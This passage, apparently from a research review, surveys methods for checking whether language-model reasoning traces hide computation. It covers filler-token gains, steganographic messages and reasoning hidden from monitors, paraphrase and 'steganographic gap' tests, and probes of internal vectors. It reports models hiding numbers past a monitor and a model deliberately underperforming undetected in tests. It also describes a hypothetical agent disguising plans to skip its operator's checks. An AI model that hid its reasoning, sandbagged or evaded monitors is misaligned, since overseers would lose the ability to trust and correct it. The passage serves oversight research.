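An auditor would not know which numbers to look for, so Brauer and colleagues also tried to decode the dots without that knowledge. They applied the logit lens at every dot in every layer of the upper half of the network to get a probability for each token in the vocabulary. They then subtracted each token's average over all questions, to remove tokens that score highly whatever the question. They summed the differences over all dots and layers and kept the 50 tokens with the highest totals. Another language model read this list, without seeing the question or the answer, and guessed what the first model had been working on.

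One such list began with the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "filler", "93", and a Chinese expression for "number five". "Np" and "uranium" appeared further down. Boron's atomic number is 5 and neptunium's (Np) is 93, so the model was evidently adding these two numbers.

The next table gives the share of correctly answered questions for which the method found the intermediate value, or both values for the two-fact sums. A value counts as found if it is among the top two tokens of the right type or, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the list, among its top two guesses.

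| Task | Model | Tokens alone | With Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 94% |
| Sum of two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 82% |
| Sum of two facts | Kimi K2 | 74% | 90% |
| Letter of a recalled name | DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 93% |
| Letter of a recalled name | Kimi K2 | 62% | 90% |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% |

A capable judge might guess well from a poor list, so Brauer and colleagues ran controls. When they gave the judge the list from a different question, it was right about 1% of the time. When they kept only the numbers in DeepSeek's lists for two-fact sums, the judge's score fell from 82% to 36%. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, it still scored 39%, presumably because it could look up the atomic numbers of the elements named. So the judge does some of the reasoning itself, but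 it starts from information inside the model being tested.

The method works well on problems whose intermediate steps are single numbers or names. It can only find what the logit lens can turn into words, and a goal or an intention may not correspond to a single word. Nobody has tested it on a model that had learned to disguise its vectors. It also needs full access to the model's vectors, so outsiders can't use it on Claude, Gemini or GPT models.

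### Designing the comparison

A higher score with filler doesn't prove that a model worked on the question at the filler positions. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models with 17 types of filler, including digits of pi and lists of animals, and found gains of up to 13 points. For one open model, Qwen3-235B, they also blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them. The gain remained on multiplication problems without solved examples. The model couldn't have worked on the problem at positions that had no access to it, so the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how later positions spread their attention.

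Filler can also lower scores for reasons unrelated to computation. Qwen3.5-397B got about 91% of multiplication problems right without filler, but close to 0% after lists of words such as fruits or colours, because it wrote long answers instead of short ones. The best type of filler can also depend on how many solved examples the prompt contains. With Qwen3-235B, types that lowered multiplication scores when there were no examples gave the best scores when there were five or ten.

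A good test therefore runs the same questions under several conditions:

- no filler
- dots, counting and the alphabet, each at several lengths from about 10 tokens to 1,000
- the same filler in scrambled order
- the same filler placed before the question
- the question repeated several times

Any solved examples in the prompt should have the same format as the test question. The tester should count replies that break the format separately from wrong answers, and discard any run in which the model reasoned in words.

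Like filler, repeating the question adds positions, but it also lets the model process the question again with the full text already in context. Greenblatt found that repeats worked about as well as filler. On sums of two facts, five repeats raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 65% to 85% when the prompt had no solved examples. Rereading probably matters if repeats help much more than dots of the same length. If the gains are equal, the extra positions may be enough to explain both, though this isn't proof. With an open model, a tester can learn more by blocking attention from the filler to the question, as Baherwani and colleagues did.

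If a task is too easy or too hard, a lack of improvement from filler tokens is hard to interpret. Qwen3-235B gained nothing on multi-step arithmetic, but it got very few of those problems right under any condition. The best tasks are ones the model sometimes gets right without filler and nearly always gets right with written reasoning.

### Is a rise from 18% to 34% real?

Suppose a tester asks 200 questions with and without filler, and accuracy rises from 18% to 34%. That is 36 correct answers without filler and 68 with it. If these were two separate groups of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

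√(0.18 × 0.82 / 200 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 200) ≈ 0.043

and the 95% confidence interval for the gain would be 16 ± 8.5 points, or roughly 7.5 to 24.5.

Because the questions are the same, the tester can do better with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions whose result changed. Say that 42 went from wrong to right and 10 from right to wrong, for a net gain of 32. If filler made no difference, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other. The test statistic is

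(42 − 10)² / (42 + 10) ≈ 19.7

If there were no real effect, a value above 3.84 would occur 5% of the time, and a split as uneven as 42 to 10 would occur about once in 100,000 tests. The confidence interval for the gain narrows to about 9 to 23 points.

The tester can't tell from the totals how many results changed, so they need to keep the result for each question. At worst, the model would lose all 36 of its original correct answers and gain 68 others. The statistic would then be 32² / 104 ≈ 9.8, and the probability of getting a value at least that large by chance is about 0.002.

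That would still be convincing for a single planned comparison, but not for the best of many. Testing 17 types of filler at three lengths each makes 51 comparisons, and two or three would pass the 5% threshold by luck. Dividing 0.05 by 51 gives a stricter threshold of about 0.001, which the 42-to-10 result passes and the worst case fails. Another solution is to choose the best filler on one set of questions and measure its effect on a new set.

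Small gains take many more questions to detect. On 1,500 two-fact sums, counting filler changed 135 of DeepSeek's answers from wrong to right, and the p-value that Brauer and colleagues report (about 0.0005) implies that roughly 80 changed from right to wrong. At the same rates, 200 questions would give about 18 changes to right and 11 to wrong, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Padding in ordinary traces

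When a model solves a system of equations over 25 dots, an operator sees only the dots and a number, so they can't check the working or tell whether a wrong answer came from a misread equation or a slip in arithmetic. Baherwani and colleagues also report that filler let Claude Opus 4.5 satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without losing accuracy on its main task. They don't claim that this would defeat a monitor in a realistic case, but the result shows that a model can use the extra computation for something other than the task the operator set.

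An operator can easily notice a long row of dots and delete it to see whether the answer changes, but ordinary padding is harder to spot. Pfau and colleagues point out that any text that takes little effort to produce could serve the same purpose as the dots, including a repetition of the user's question. An agent's trace is full of such text, such as restated instructions, copied file headers and filled-in standard forms. Greenblatt considers his scores with filler more representative of the risk than his scores without it, because models will usually have some spare tokens to compute over.

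It is unclear how much models use ordinary padding this way. These experiments used fixed sequences and short questions, and writing even a dull sentence takes some computation. Baherwani and colleagues tried to strengthen the effect in Qwen3-235B with further training, but this produced no lasting benefit from filler at test time. For now, an operator should assume a model that clearly gains from filler may do somewhat more unwritten work in a wordy trace than its ordinary no-CoT score suggests.

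Padding lets a model do more at once, but it doesn't let the model plan further ahead. An agent could use padding to compare many possible shortcuts and pick one. But it would have to put intermediate results into the words it writes to work through a long series of dependent steps, such as predicting how the operator would respond and then deciding what to do about that response. A reader could follow those results as long as the words kept their usual meaning.

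## Testing whether the text means something other than it says

A trace is useful only if the model uses words in roughly the sense the reader gives them. The two senses can differ in four ways, and a test that detects one may miss the others.

### Four cases

Words can drift from ordinary usage without anyone hiding anything. Suppose an agent that maintains websites keeps writing "lantern the settings, then retry". A reader who compares enough of its traces might work out that "lantern" means "back up".

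Readers can see at a glance that openly illegible reasoning needs investigating, even though they can't follow it. For example, a model asked to plan deliveries might write forty lines like "vel 3 oro, tam 7 oro" and then produce a good plan.

Ordinary text can contain a hidden message. For example, an agent uses the phrasing of a routine progress report to tell a second agent that an inspection starts at noon. The first agent already knows this before writing, so it is using the text to pass on a fact, not to reason.

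In steganographic reasoning, a model hides the steps of its reasoning in text that appears to be about something else. For example, a model could write what reads as a comparison of hotels while working out, over many steps, which of its operator's checks it could skip. It encodes each intermediate result in the text about hotels and reads it back to take the next step.

Steganographic reasoning would do the most damage to oversight. Long chains of reasoning need text, so if no long plan appears in a trace, an overseer can argue that the model didn't make one. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, point out that this argument holds only if the trace can't contain the plan disguised as something else. Illegible text would also undermine the argument, but the overseer would notice it and could stop relying on the trace.

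### Odd words in real traces

Drift has already happened in commercial models. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study of o3 and o4-mini by OpenAI, which developed both models, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Words such as "marinade", "illusions", "overshadow" and "watchers" appeared in the reasoning far more often than expected, often with more than one meaning. Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, mention that METR also found "marinade" in the reasoning of another model, GPT-5.

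A word with several meanings is harder to interpret than a foreign word, because a glossary can't show which meaning applies. The reader has to rely on context, such as what the agent did next. That may be enough to explain a past action, but it doesn't help someone who wants to stop an action before it happens.

The drift may occur because nothing prevents it. Fang and Marks note that developers don't usually train reasoning models to keep their chains of thought in natural language. If training rewards only the final answer, a model isn't penalized for using a word in an unusual sense. The odd words could also be shorthand for phrases that the model would otherwise write out many times.

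They could also be left over from training. A word that contributed nothing may have appeared by chance in many successful attempts, so that training reinforced it. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) allow for harmless artefacts of this kind. They reproduce a strange passage from o3 and say it could be either harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning.

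An operator can partly tell these explanations apart by deleting the odd words and having the model continue. If the words are residue, the model's answers should stay the same. If they are shorthand, accuracy should fall, and replacing each word with a correct plain-English phrase should restore it. A conspicuous word like "marinade" would be a poor way to hide something, and none of the explanations requires the model to be hiding anything.

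### Hiding a number and hiding a calculation

The two main studies of steganographic reasoning measure whether models can do it, not whether they are inclined to. Both studies also compare it with the simpler task of hiding a message the model already knows.

In the simpler task in *NEST* (Karpov, 2026), 34 models had to hide a sequence of numbers, 4 to 50 digits long, in the answer to an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. With four digits to hide, it got 92% of the numbers right and the whole sequence right in 54% of trials. With 16 digits, it got 29% of the numbers right and never the whole sequence. Single-digit numbers were much easier, and it hid eight of them correctly in every trial.

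Many models scored close to zero at every length. Average accuracy rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5 but did not rise steadily among the GPT models, partly because newer ones refused more often. A low score from a model that refuses is little evidence that it lacks the ability.

The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw only the everyday question and the answer. When three leading models hid sequences, it caught fewer than 12% of them in any group, and only about 1% when Opus 4.5 hid single-digit numbers.

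Karpov then tested reasoning on five models, using multi-step arithmetic, long additions, linear equations and mazes. The difficulty varied by model, and Karpov kept only problems that the model solved with plain written reasoning but got wrong when it had to answer immediately. Each model then had to solve these problems in hidden form while answering an unrelated question. For comparison, it also tried them after writing 400 dots.

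A full success required the model to answer correctly without its calculation being detected, on a problem it got wrong both when it answered immediately and when it answered after the dots. Across 18 combinations of model and problem type, with 50 problems each, the success rate was never above 11%, and in most combinations it was zero.

The next table shows how many problems only one of the two methods worked on. Hidden reasoning counts as working if the answer was right and the monitor detected no open reasoning.

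| Model | Only hidden reasoning worked | Only dots worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11 | 14 |

Karpov concludes that a model gets at least as much from meaningless filler as from hidden reasoning. The comparison is somewhat unfair to hidden reasoning, because the model had to get it past a monitor, whereas with filler dots it only had to answer correctly. The advantage of dots is much too large to be chance for the three Claude models, but it could be chance for the GPT models. McNemar's test gives 3.0 for GPT-5.4 and 0.4 for GPT-5.4-mini, both below the usual significance threshold of 3.84. The results therefore show that hidden reasoning had no advantage over dots, but not that it was worse for every model.

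Some models ignored the instruction and reasoned openly, some refused, and others wrote disguised text that contained no coherent message or led to a wrong answer. No model, in any combination tested, both solved many of the hidden problems and escaped the monitor.

Karpov used only prompts, and only one kind of disguise for the reasoning problems. A model might learn through training to do what it can't do from a prompt alone.

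### What training adds

In a September 2026 study that included training, Schulz and colleagues compared three abilities: hiding given numbers in an ordinary answer, calculating in openly illegible text with no other task, and calculating in text that looks like an answer to something else. In one calculation, the model kept a running total and recorded only the remainder after dividing by 2 or 3. In the other, it tracked a ball under five shuffled cups, which requires written steps if there are enough shuffles. GPT-5-mini rated how suspicious the answers looked.

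Eight leading models were first given instructions and examples but no training. Several hid messages accurately without looking suspicious, but essentially none were both accurate and unsuspicious at steganographic reasoning. The models got the first few intermediate values right and then did no better than chance. On the cups task, no model did better than it did when answering immediately.

Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out the first few steps inside a forward pass and then wrote down the results, which amounts to hiding a message. Giving GPT-5.5 more examples didn't help. It could hide messages when given only a description, and after a few examples it could calculate in illegible text well enough to do better than when it answered immediately.

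Reinforcement learning gave a similar result with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model learned to calculate in illegible text almost at once, and within about 100 training steps it had learned to hide messages. But after 760 steps of training in steganographic reasoning, it got only 69% of the intermediate values right, compared with 50% for guessing.

A model that fails under reinforcement learning may be capable of the behaviour but never come across it. Schulz and colleagues therefore also trained six models directly on correct examples. This table gives the number of training steps each model needed to reach 95% accuracy, or the final accuracy and number of steps for models that didn't reach it.

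| Model | Running total: message | Running total: hidden reasoning | Cups: message | Cups: hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | 40% after 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | 39% after 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | 52% after 21,000 | 1,900 | 50% after 19,000 |
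| Inkling | 1,000 | 36% after 2,000 | not tested | not tested |

Every model learned to calculate in illegible text within 200 training steps. Models learned steganographic reasoning in six cases, where it took 2.4 to 20 times as long to learn as messages, and had not learned it in the other five when training stopped. Two of those five runs, Qwen on the cups and Inkling, lasted only twice as many steps as messages had needed, so the models might have learned it with longer training.

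Schulz and colleagues note that training a model against a monitor has produced encoded reasoning in experiments. But their own results are a reason not to assume that steganographic reasoning would soon follow, because models learned its two components easily but learned to combine them only with difficulty.

### The task that made it easy

The results were very different when the visible task was a packing puzzle, in which a model tries out many combinations of items. Without any training, GPT-5.5 got all 24 intermediate values of a hidden calculation right. Its final answer was correct 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it answered immediately. None of the other eight models managed this. With reinforcement learning, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model went from chance to 100% on a nine-step calculation in about 20 training steps.

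That training rewarded every correct intermediate value, which is unrealistic. When Schulz and colleagues rewarded only the final answer, the same model stayed at chance. A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters still reached 100% by step 30, and it began to record the intermediate values correctly without being rewarded for it.

Schulz and colleagues tested whether models used the hidden values by changing one value in a model's own text and letting it continue. A model that was calculating outside the text would have ignored the change. Beyond the first three or four values, no successful model returned to the correct sequence. Most carried the error forward, and the rest lost track. They call this good but not conclusive evidence, because a model may behave unusually when its text contains an error it didn't make.

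They suspect that steganographic reasoning is hard because a model has to recover the last result from the text, calculate the next one, disguise it, and continue a sensible sentence about something else, all in one forward pass. In the packing puzzle, almost any combination is sensible to try next, so the visible task takes hardly any work. The experiments weren't designed to test this explanation.

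If this is right, progress in answering without written reasoning could also make steganographic reasoning easier, because a model that can fit more steps into one pass can more easily calculate and disguise the calculation at the same time. Schulz and colleagues applied reinforcement learning only to small and medium-sized models, and within each setting only the more capable model learned steganographic reasoning. Their results may therefore not hold for models like GPT-6 Astra.

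An agent's ordinary work also involves many arbitrary choices, such as variable names in a program. Schulz and colleagues recommend that monitors look closely at these choices. An operator could also change some automatically, for example by renaming variables before the agent rereads its code. This would disrupt a calculation that depended on the names without breaking the program.

### The negative finding on Astra

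OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the company has seen no evidence of steganographic reasoning. OpenAI infers that Astra's ability to evade monitors may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This follows if Astra really can't reason steganographically, because any long reasoning would then appear openly in the text.

But failing to find steganographic reasoning is weak evidence that Astra can't do it. Successful steganographic reasoning looks like ordinary text, so someone who reads ordinary traces will probably find nothing whether it is there or not. A direct test of the ability depends on the model performing as well as it can, and OpenAI reports in the same overview that Astra can deliberately underperform in tests without being detected.

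Schulz and colleagues also list three possible reasons why nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a production model: training puts little pressure on the chain of thought, models have little control over what they write there, and the skill is hard to learn. The second reason is weaker for Astra, because OpenAI found that it controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol does.

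In a September 9 note in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. The finding on steganographic reasoning would be more convincing if OpenAI showed that the same search detects such reasoning in a model known to use it, such as the Qwen models trained on the packing puzzle. The two capability studies make the finding more plausible, but neither tested Astra.

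### Paraphrasing the trace

In a paraphrase test, a second model rewrites the trace in different words, and the original model answers from the rewritten version. If the model was using the plain meaning of the text, its accuracy should hardly change. If it was using something in the exact wording that the paraphrase removed, accuracy should fall towards the level it reaches without any reasoning.

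Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right without written reasoning, 85% with it, and 84% after paraphrase. The reasoning originally added 45 points and still adds 44, so the share of the gain that survives is

(84 − 40) / (85 − 40) = 44 / 45 ≈ 98%

This suggests that nearly all the useful content was in the plain meaning, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of questions. With 200 questions, a one-point loss could come from 7 answers changing from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. The 95% confidence interval for the loss would then be about −2.4 to 4.4 points, so the exact wording could still account for up to a tenth of the gain.

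The test also needs questions on which written reasoning makes a large difference. Astra can nearly always do school arithmetic without writing anything, so paraphrasing its reasoning would hardly lower its score, whatever the text contained.

Karpov cites two earlier paraphrasing experiments as weak evidence against steganographic reasoning. Lanham and colleagues paraphrased between 20% and 100% of their model's reasoning and found no sign of steganography. Fabien Roger trained Claude 3.7 to use paraphrased reasoning and found no sign of encoded reasoning either.

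Anthropic has used a version of the test to check whether reinforcement learning taught a model to encode its reasoning. Anthropic collects the trained model's traces, has another model paraphrase them, and then trains one copy of the base model on the traces and another on the paraphrases. If the first copy does better, the traces may have contained something that the paraphrases lost. Anwar and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only leading AI company to have published an evaluation meant to rule out encoded reasoning.

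Accuracy can fall even when the model's reasoning contains no private code, because the paraphraser may leave out a necessary step or copy a number wrongly. In Anthropic's version of the test, the paraphrases may also be harder to learn from for some unrelated reason. Testers can estimate the damage by paraphrasing solutions written by people, which don't contain the model's private code. If accuracy drops just as much on those, the paraphraser is probably the cause.

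The more serious problem for an overseer is that these tests can miss hidden information. Zhou and May (2026) found in *Conceptual Steganography* that information carried in the pattern of reasoning steps survives paraphrase better than information carried in the choice of words. A base model may also fail to learn a code from a limited number of traces, and Anthropic's comparison would then show no difference even though the original model used the code.

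A trace often contains the answer near the end, and the paraphrase will repeat it. The model can then copy the answer even if the paraphrase destroyed every step that led to it, so testers should cut the trace off before the answer appears. A capable paraphraser might also solve the problem itself and repair the text. Testers can guard against this by using a paraphraser that does badly on the questions on its own.

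The test also covers only the task on which the tester measures accuracy. If a comparison of hotels contains hidden reasoning about the operator's checks, a paraphrase could destroy the hidden reasoning without making the choice of hotel any worse.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues compare how much a trace helps two readers. The receiver is the model under suspicion, which can use any code in its own text. The sentinel is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both answer the same questions with and without the trace, and neither may write any reasoning of its own. The usable information in the trace is the improvement each one gets from it:

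I(receiver) = receiver's score with the trace − its score without it

I(sentinel) = sentinel's score with the trace − its score without it

steganographic gap = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

normalised gap = 1 − I(sentinel) / I(receiver)

The score can be accuracy or any other measure of success. In the formal definition, each score is the highest average that any method available to that reader could achieve. In practice, testers estimate it by averaging over many traces.

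Suppose the trace raises the receiver's accuracy from 40% to 85% and the sentinel's from 38% to 50%. The receiver gains 45 points and the sentinel 12, so the gap is 33 points. The normalised gap is 1 − 12/45 ≈ 0.73, which means the sentinel missed about 73% of the information the receiver could use. If the sentinel's accuracy had risen to 83%, both readers would have gained 45 points and the gap would be zero.

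To validate the measure, Anwar and colleagues used cases where they knew how much one reader was missing. In one experiment, they enciphered a growing share of the words only in the sentinel's copy of the trace. When the sentinel was as capable as the other reader, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 for a fully readable copy to 1 for a fully enciphered one.

In another experiment, they trained models to use private words while tracking coin flips. The normalised gap between the model with the larger private vocabulary and a sentinel was 0.92 when the sentinel knew none of those words and 0.29 when it knew some. The gap was about zero when both readers were the same model.

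The choice of sentinel can distort the result. A weaker sentinel sometimes produced a negative gap because it had more to gain from a readable trace. In a test with loan applications, both readers predicted the decision correctly 88% of the time when they had the text. The sentinel gained twice as much because it started from a lower score, so the normalised gap was −1. A tester who saw only that figure wouldn't know that both readers had reached the same accuracy.

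A newer sentinel isn't necessarily better either. When the receiver was a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write in a cipher, sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than sentinels based on GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from the same family may partly understand each other's ciphers, or that the newer models have stricter safeguards. Trying several sentinels therefore makes sense. So does giving them time to study the trace, because on the coin-flip task, sentinels that could reason for longer worked out the private words more often, and the gap shrank.

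The gap also depends on what the two readers are asked. Anwar and colleagues applied a cipher that obscured words but left numbers readable. When the readers were asked to solve the original problem, the gap stayed near zero because the numbers were enough. When they were asked whether the trace mentioned being tested, the gap rose sharply. An operator who asks only about the model's official task could therefore miss encoded reasoning about other things, such as being tested.

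A gap of zero doesn't show that a trace is honest. In the loan test, a model wrote summaries whose tone hinted at the applicant's nationality. The hints affected the decision, but an ordinary model could use them just as well, so there was no positive gap. The measure detects information that one reader can use and another can't, so it isn't designed to detect a hint that any attentive reader could notice or a false reason stated in plain language.

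A positive gap doesn't prove concealment either. A model may simply understand its own terse notes better than another model does. That would still be a problem for an operator who can't follow the notes, but the remedy might be to train the model to write more clearly rather than investigate it for deception.

The normalised figure is also unreliable when the trace barely helps the receiver. If the receiver gains two points and the sentinel gains one, the normalised gap is 0.5, but a few lucky answers could produce the whole gap.

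The method works only if a tester can show the same trace to both models and safely check their responses, and if the hidden content affects something the test measures. A message that becomes useful only next month would produce no gap today. Anwar and colleagues treat "encoded" and "steganographic" reasoning as the same thing. Their simulations mostly used ciphers and private words that a reader could see were odd, so the measure still needs testing on long calculations hidden in ordinary text.

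### Decoding openly ciphered reasoning

When a trace is illegible, the model's internal vectors may still represent its content in ordinary language. Fang and Marks tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model they had trained to think in a simple cipher and answer in English. They knew the cipher, so they could check the results, but the decoding method didn't use it.

Fang and Marks asked the model 50 questions, and it got 72% right. One question asked for the capital of the home state of the first American woman in space, so the model had to identify Sally Ride, then California, where she was born, then Sacramento. When they deciphered its reasoning, they found the right person in about 74% of the traces and the right state in about 84%, allowing for small spelling mistakes.

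They then applied the logit lens at each token of the ciphered text. In the later-middle layers, the vector often decoded to the English word the model was about to write in cipher. The match was best around layer 58, while layer 40 gave mostly nonsense. For a question about the US president in 1905, the decoded words included "Roosevelt", "born", "New York" and "Albany" in the right order, although the visible text was unreadable.

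To turn such fragments into a readable account, Fang and Marks removed repeated words and kept only the tokens the logit lens predicted with high confidence. A small language model then rewrote the remaining tokens as a paragraph, and a larger one graded how closely the paragraph matched the real reasoning. Keeping only the confident predictions improved the grades considerably, but averaging several layers hardly helped. Fang and Marks describe the final accuracy as substantial.

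Some of that accuracy may come from the model that rewrote the fragments. It could supply Theodore Roosevelt's birthplace, New York, from its training data even if the fragments didn't contain it. The graders' comparisons with unrelated traces and with the raw cipher don't rule this out. A stricter test would use invented facts, or problems in which the original model makes a mistake that the rewriting model would be unlikely to produce on its own.

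The training method probably also made decoding easier. Fang and Marks lightly trained the model on ciphered copies of its own English reasoning, so it could keep most of its existing processing and convert each word near the end of the forward pass. They warn that a code which develops during reinforcement learning might not match English word for word, and that the vectors behind it might be less closely tied to English. If decoding such a code produced nonsense, an operator couldn't conclude that the text was meaningless.

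Steganographic text would probably be even harder to decode. Its vectors have to both predict the visible words about hotels and carry the hidden calculation, and the logit lens might show only the words about hotels. This readable result could then reassure an operator even though the decoding had missed the hidden calculation.

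## Reading the internal states when the text is missing or doubtful

An operator with access to a model's weights can save its internal vectors during a run and search them for steps that the text leaves out. Researchers have used the logit lens to recover numbers from rows of dots and English words from ciphered reasoning. The choice between this and other tools depends mainly on how much the operator already knows about what to look for.

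### Choosing a tool

A probe needs the most knowledge in advance. The operator must have one specific question, such as whether an agent copied an answer that someone had left in its prompt, and a set of runs for which they already know whether it did. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that

score = w · h + b

is high for vectors h from runs with copying and low for the others. Collecting the labelled runs is most of the cost. After that, a probe needs so little computation that it can check every token a model writes. Its typical error is to pick up something that merely accompanied copying in the labelled runs, such as short answers, and then fail on runs where the two no longer go together.

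The logit lens needs no labelled runs and takes nearly as little compute, because it uses the model's own output layer. But it gives single words, so it helps only when the steps of a method correspond to words or numbers. In early layers it often gives nonsense, and in the last few layers it mostly gives the word the model is about to write.

An operator with no specific suspicion can use a verbaliser, a language model trained to describe vectors in sentences. Some verbalisers, called activation oracles, answer questions such as whether the model recognises that it is being tested, while others describe a vector without being asked a question. Verbalisers cost the most to train and run, and their typical error is inventing things. Asking a question can make this worse, because an oracle can guess a plausible answer from the question alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised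 Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simple rewording shifted their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction.

### Detecting whether a hint changed the answer

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared ways of monitoring models with and without continuous thoughts. They used four versions of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. One answered immediately, one wrote out its reasoning, and two used continuous thoughts. The last two came from CODI and SIM-CoT. SIM-CoT's decoder can also turn the finished model's vectors into text.

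Each question came with a hint in which the user mentioned their own guess at the answer. The model counted as relying on the hint if it gave the hinted answer only when the hint was present. A monitor had to detect this using only the run with the hint. The hints were always correct. Wrong hints would have made the task too easy, because a model that gives the same wrong answer as the hint almost certainly got it from there.

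Most of the monitors were language models, fine-tuned to detect reliance from the question and whatever text was available. The probe used the vectors at the answer. Ferreira and colleagues scored the monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a random case of reliance than to a random case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. In the table, "familiar" questions come from the dataset the monitor trained on, and "new" ones come from another dataset of the same kind. The familiar scores are calculated from the reported new scores and changes between the two.

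| Model | What the monitor reads | Arithmetic, familiar | Arithmetic, new | Everyday questions, familiar | Everyday questions, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | Answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Answers at once | Vectors (probe) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | Reasoning and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Vectors (probe) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
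| CODI | Answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Logit-lens words and answer | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Vectors (probe) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Logit-lens words and answer | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Decoded steps and answer | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Vectors (probe) | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

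Written reasoning helped the monitor on arithmetic because hints often left a visible contradiction, as when the model calculated 80 and then answered 60. The answer contradicted the last calculated step in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 4% of the others. On everyday questions, a model can write a plausible reason for almost any option, and the reasoning failed to mention the chosen option in 26% of cases where the model relied on the hint and 7% of the others. Ferreira and colleagues then created contradictions by replacing the reasoning in the cases of reliance with reasoning from random other questions, and the monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

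For the models with continuous thoughts, the logit lens recovered most of this advantage on arithmetic but none of it on everyday questions. The probe did best in most settings. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the level of access matter more than whether the model reasons in text or in vectors.

This helps an operator who has full access and a specific question, but the probe detects only that the hint changed the answer, not which of several possible methods the model used to get from one to the other. The probe did just as well on the model that answers at once, which has no intermediate steps to read, and it relied mostly on the vectors at the answer itself. When Ferreira and colleagues trained probes only on the continuous thoughts, the probes could still detect reliance on the hint to some extent, though less well on everyday questions.

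An AUROC of 0.9 is also less impressive when the behaviour is rare. A monitor with that score might catch 82% of real cases and wrongly flag 18% of the others. If 100 of 10,000 runs relied on a hint, the monitor would flag 82 of them along with 1,782 runs that did not, so fewer than one alarm in 20 would be correct.

The SIM-CoT probe also did poorly on new questions. Its score fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on everyday questions, barely better than guessing, although the behaviour and the form of the hint hadn't changed. The models were small, and Ferreira and colleagues had to train them to use the hints, because the original CODI and SIM-CoT models did worse on arithmetic when the prompt contained the right answer. A habit that a model acquires without such training may be harder for a probe to detect.

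### Recovering the steps from continuous thoughts

Ferreira and colleagues mention two studies that come closer to reading the reasoning itself. Ramjee (2026) probed the continuous thoughts of a Coconut-style model with planted misaligned reasoning, and could detect it even when the output looked aligned. This matters for oversight because someone who read only the output would have missed it. However, whoever plants the reasoning can label the runs that contain it, while an operator who suspects a problem of unknown kind has no such labels.

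In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a method based on the logit lens to recover some of the intermediate arithmetic from Coconut and CODI. Arithmetic suits this approach because the steps are numbers, so researchers know what form to look for.

When the steps are less regular, SIM-CoT's decoder can produce repetitive or wrong text. On everyday questions, it produced nearly the same sentence for every vector. For a question about where the United States keeps its gold reserve, it gave variations on "People tend to go to a vacation in a house". On arithmetic, the decoded steps varied more, but many were wrong. One question asked how many of 600 newspapers went to a district if two others got 198 and 209. The model gave the right answer, 193, but the decoded steps included "198/3=60". The hint contained the answer, so we can't tell from the decoded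 text alone whether the vectors held no useful calculation or the decoder misread them.

Changing the vectors can help, because a vector that holds a step the model uses should affect the answer. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, tried this with Coconut and CODI on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They first trained a linear formula to turn continuous thoughts into the vectors of matching written steps, and it succeeded to a considerable degree. The model's own output layer also gave the right top token for 38% of steps. They then measured how often various changes altered the final answer:

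| Change | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all the continuous thoughts | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
| Turn an early thought towards a vector that supports the answer | 21.5% |
| Shift an early thought in the direction that makes the answer likelier | 24.1% |
| Replace all the thoughts with those from another problem | 2.5% |
| Replace written reasoning with that from another problem | 95.0% |

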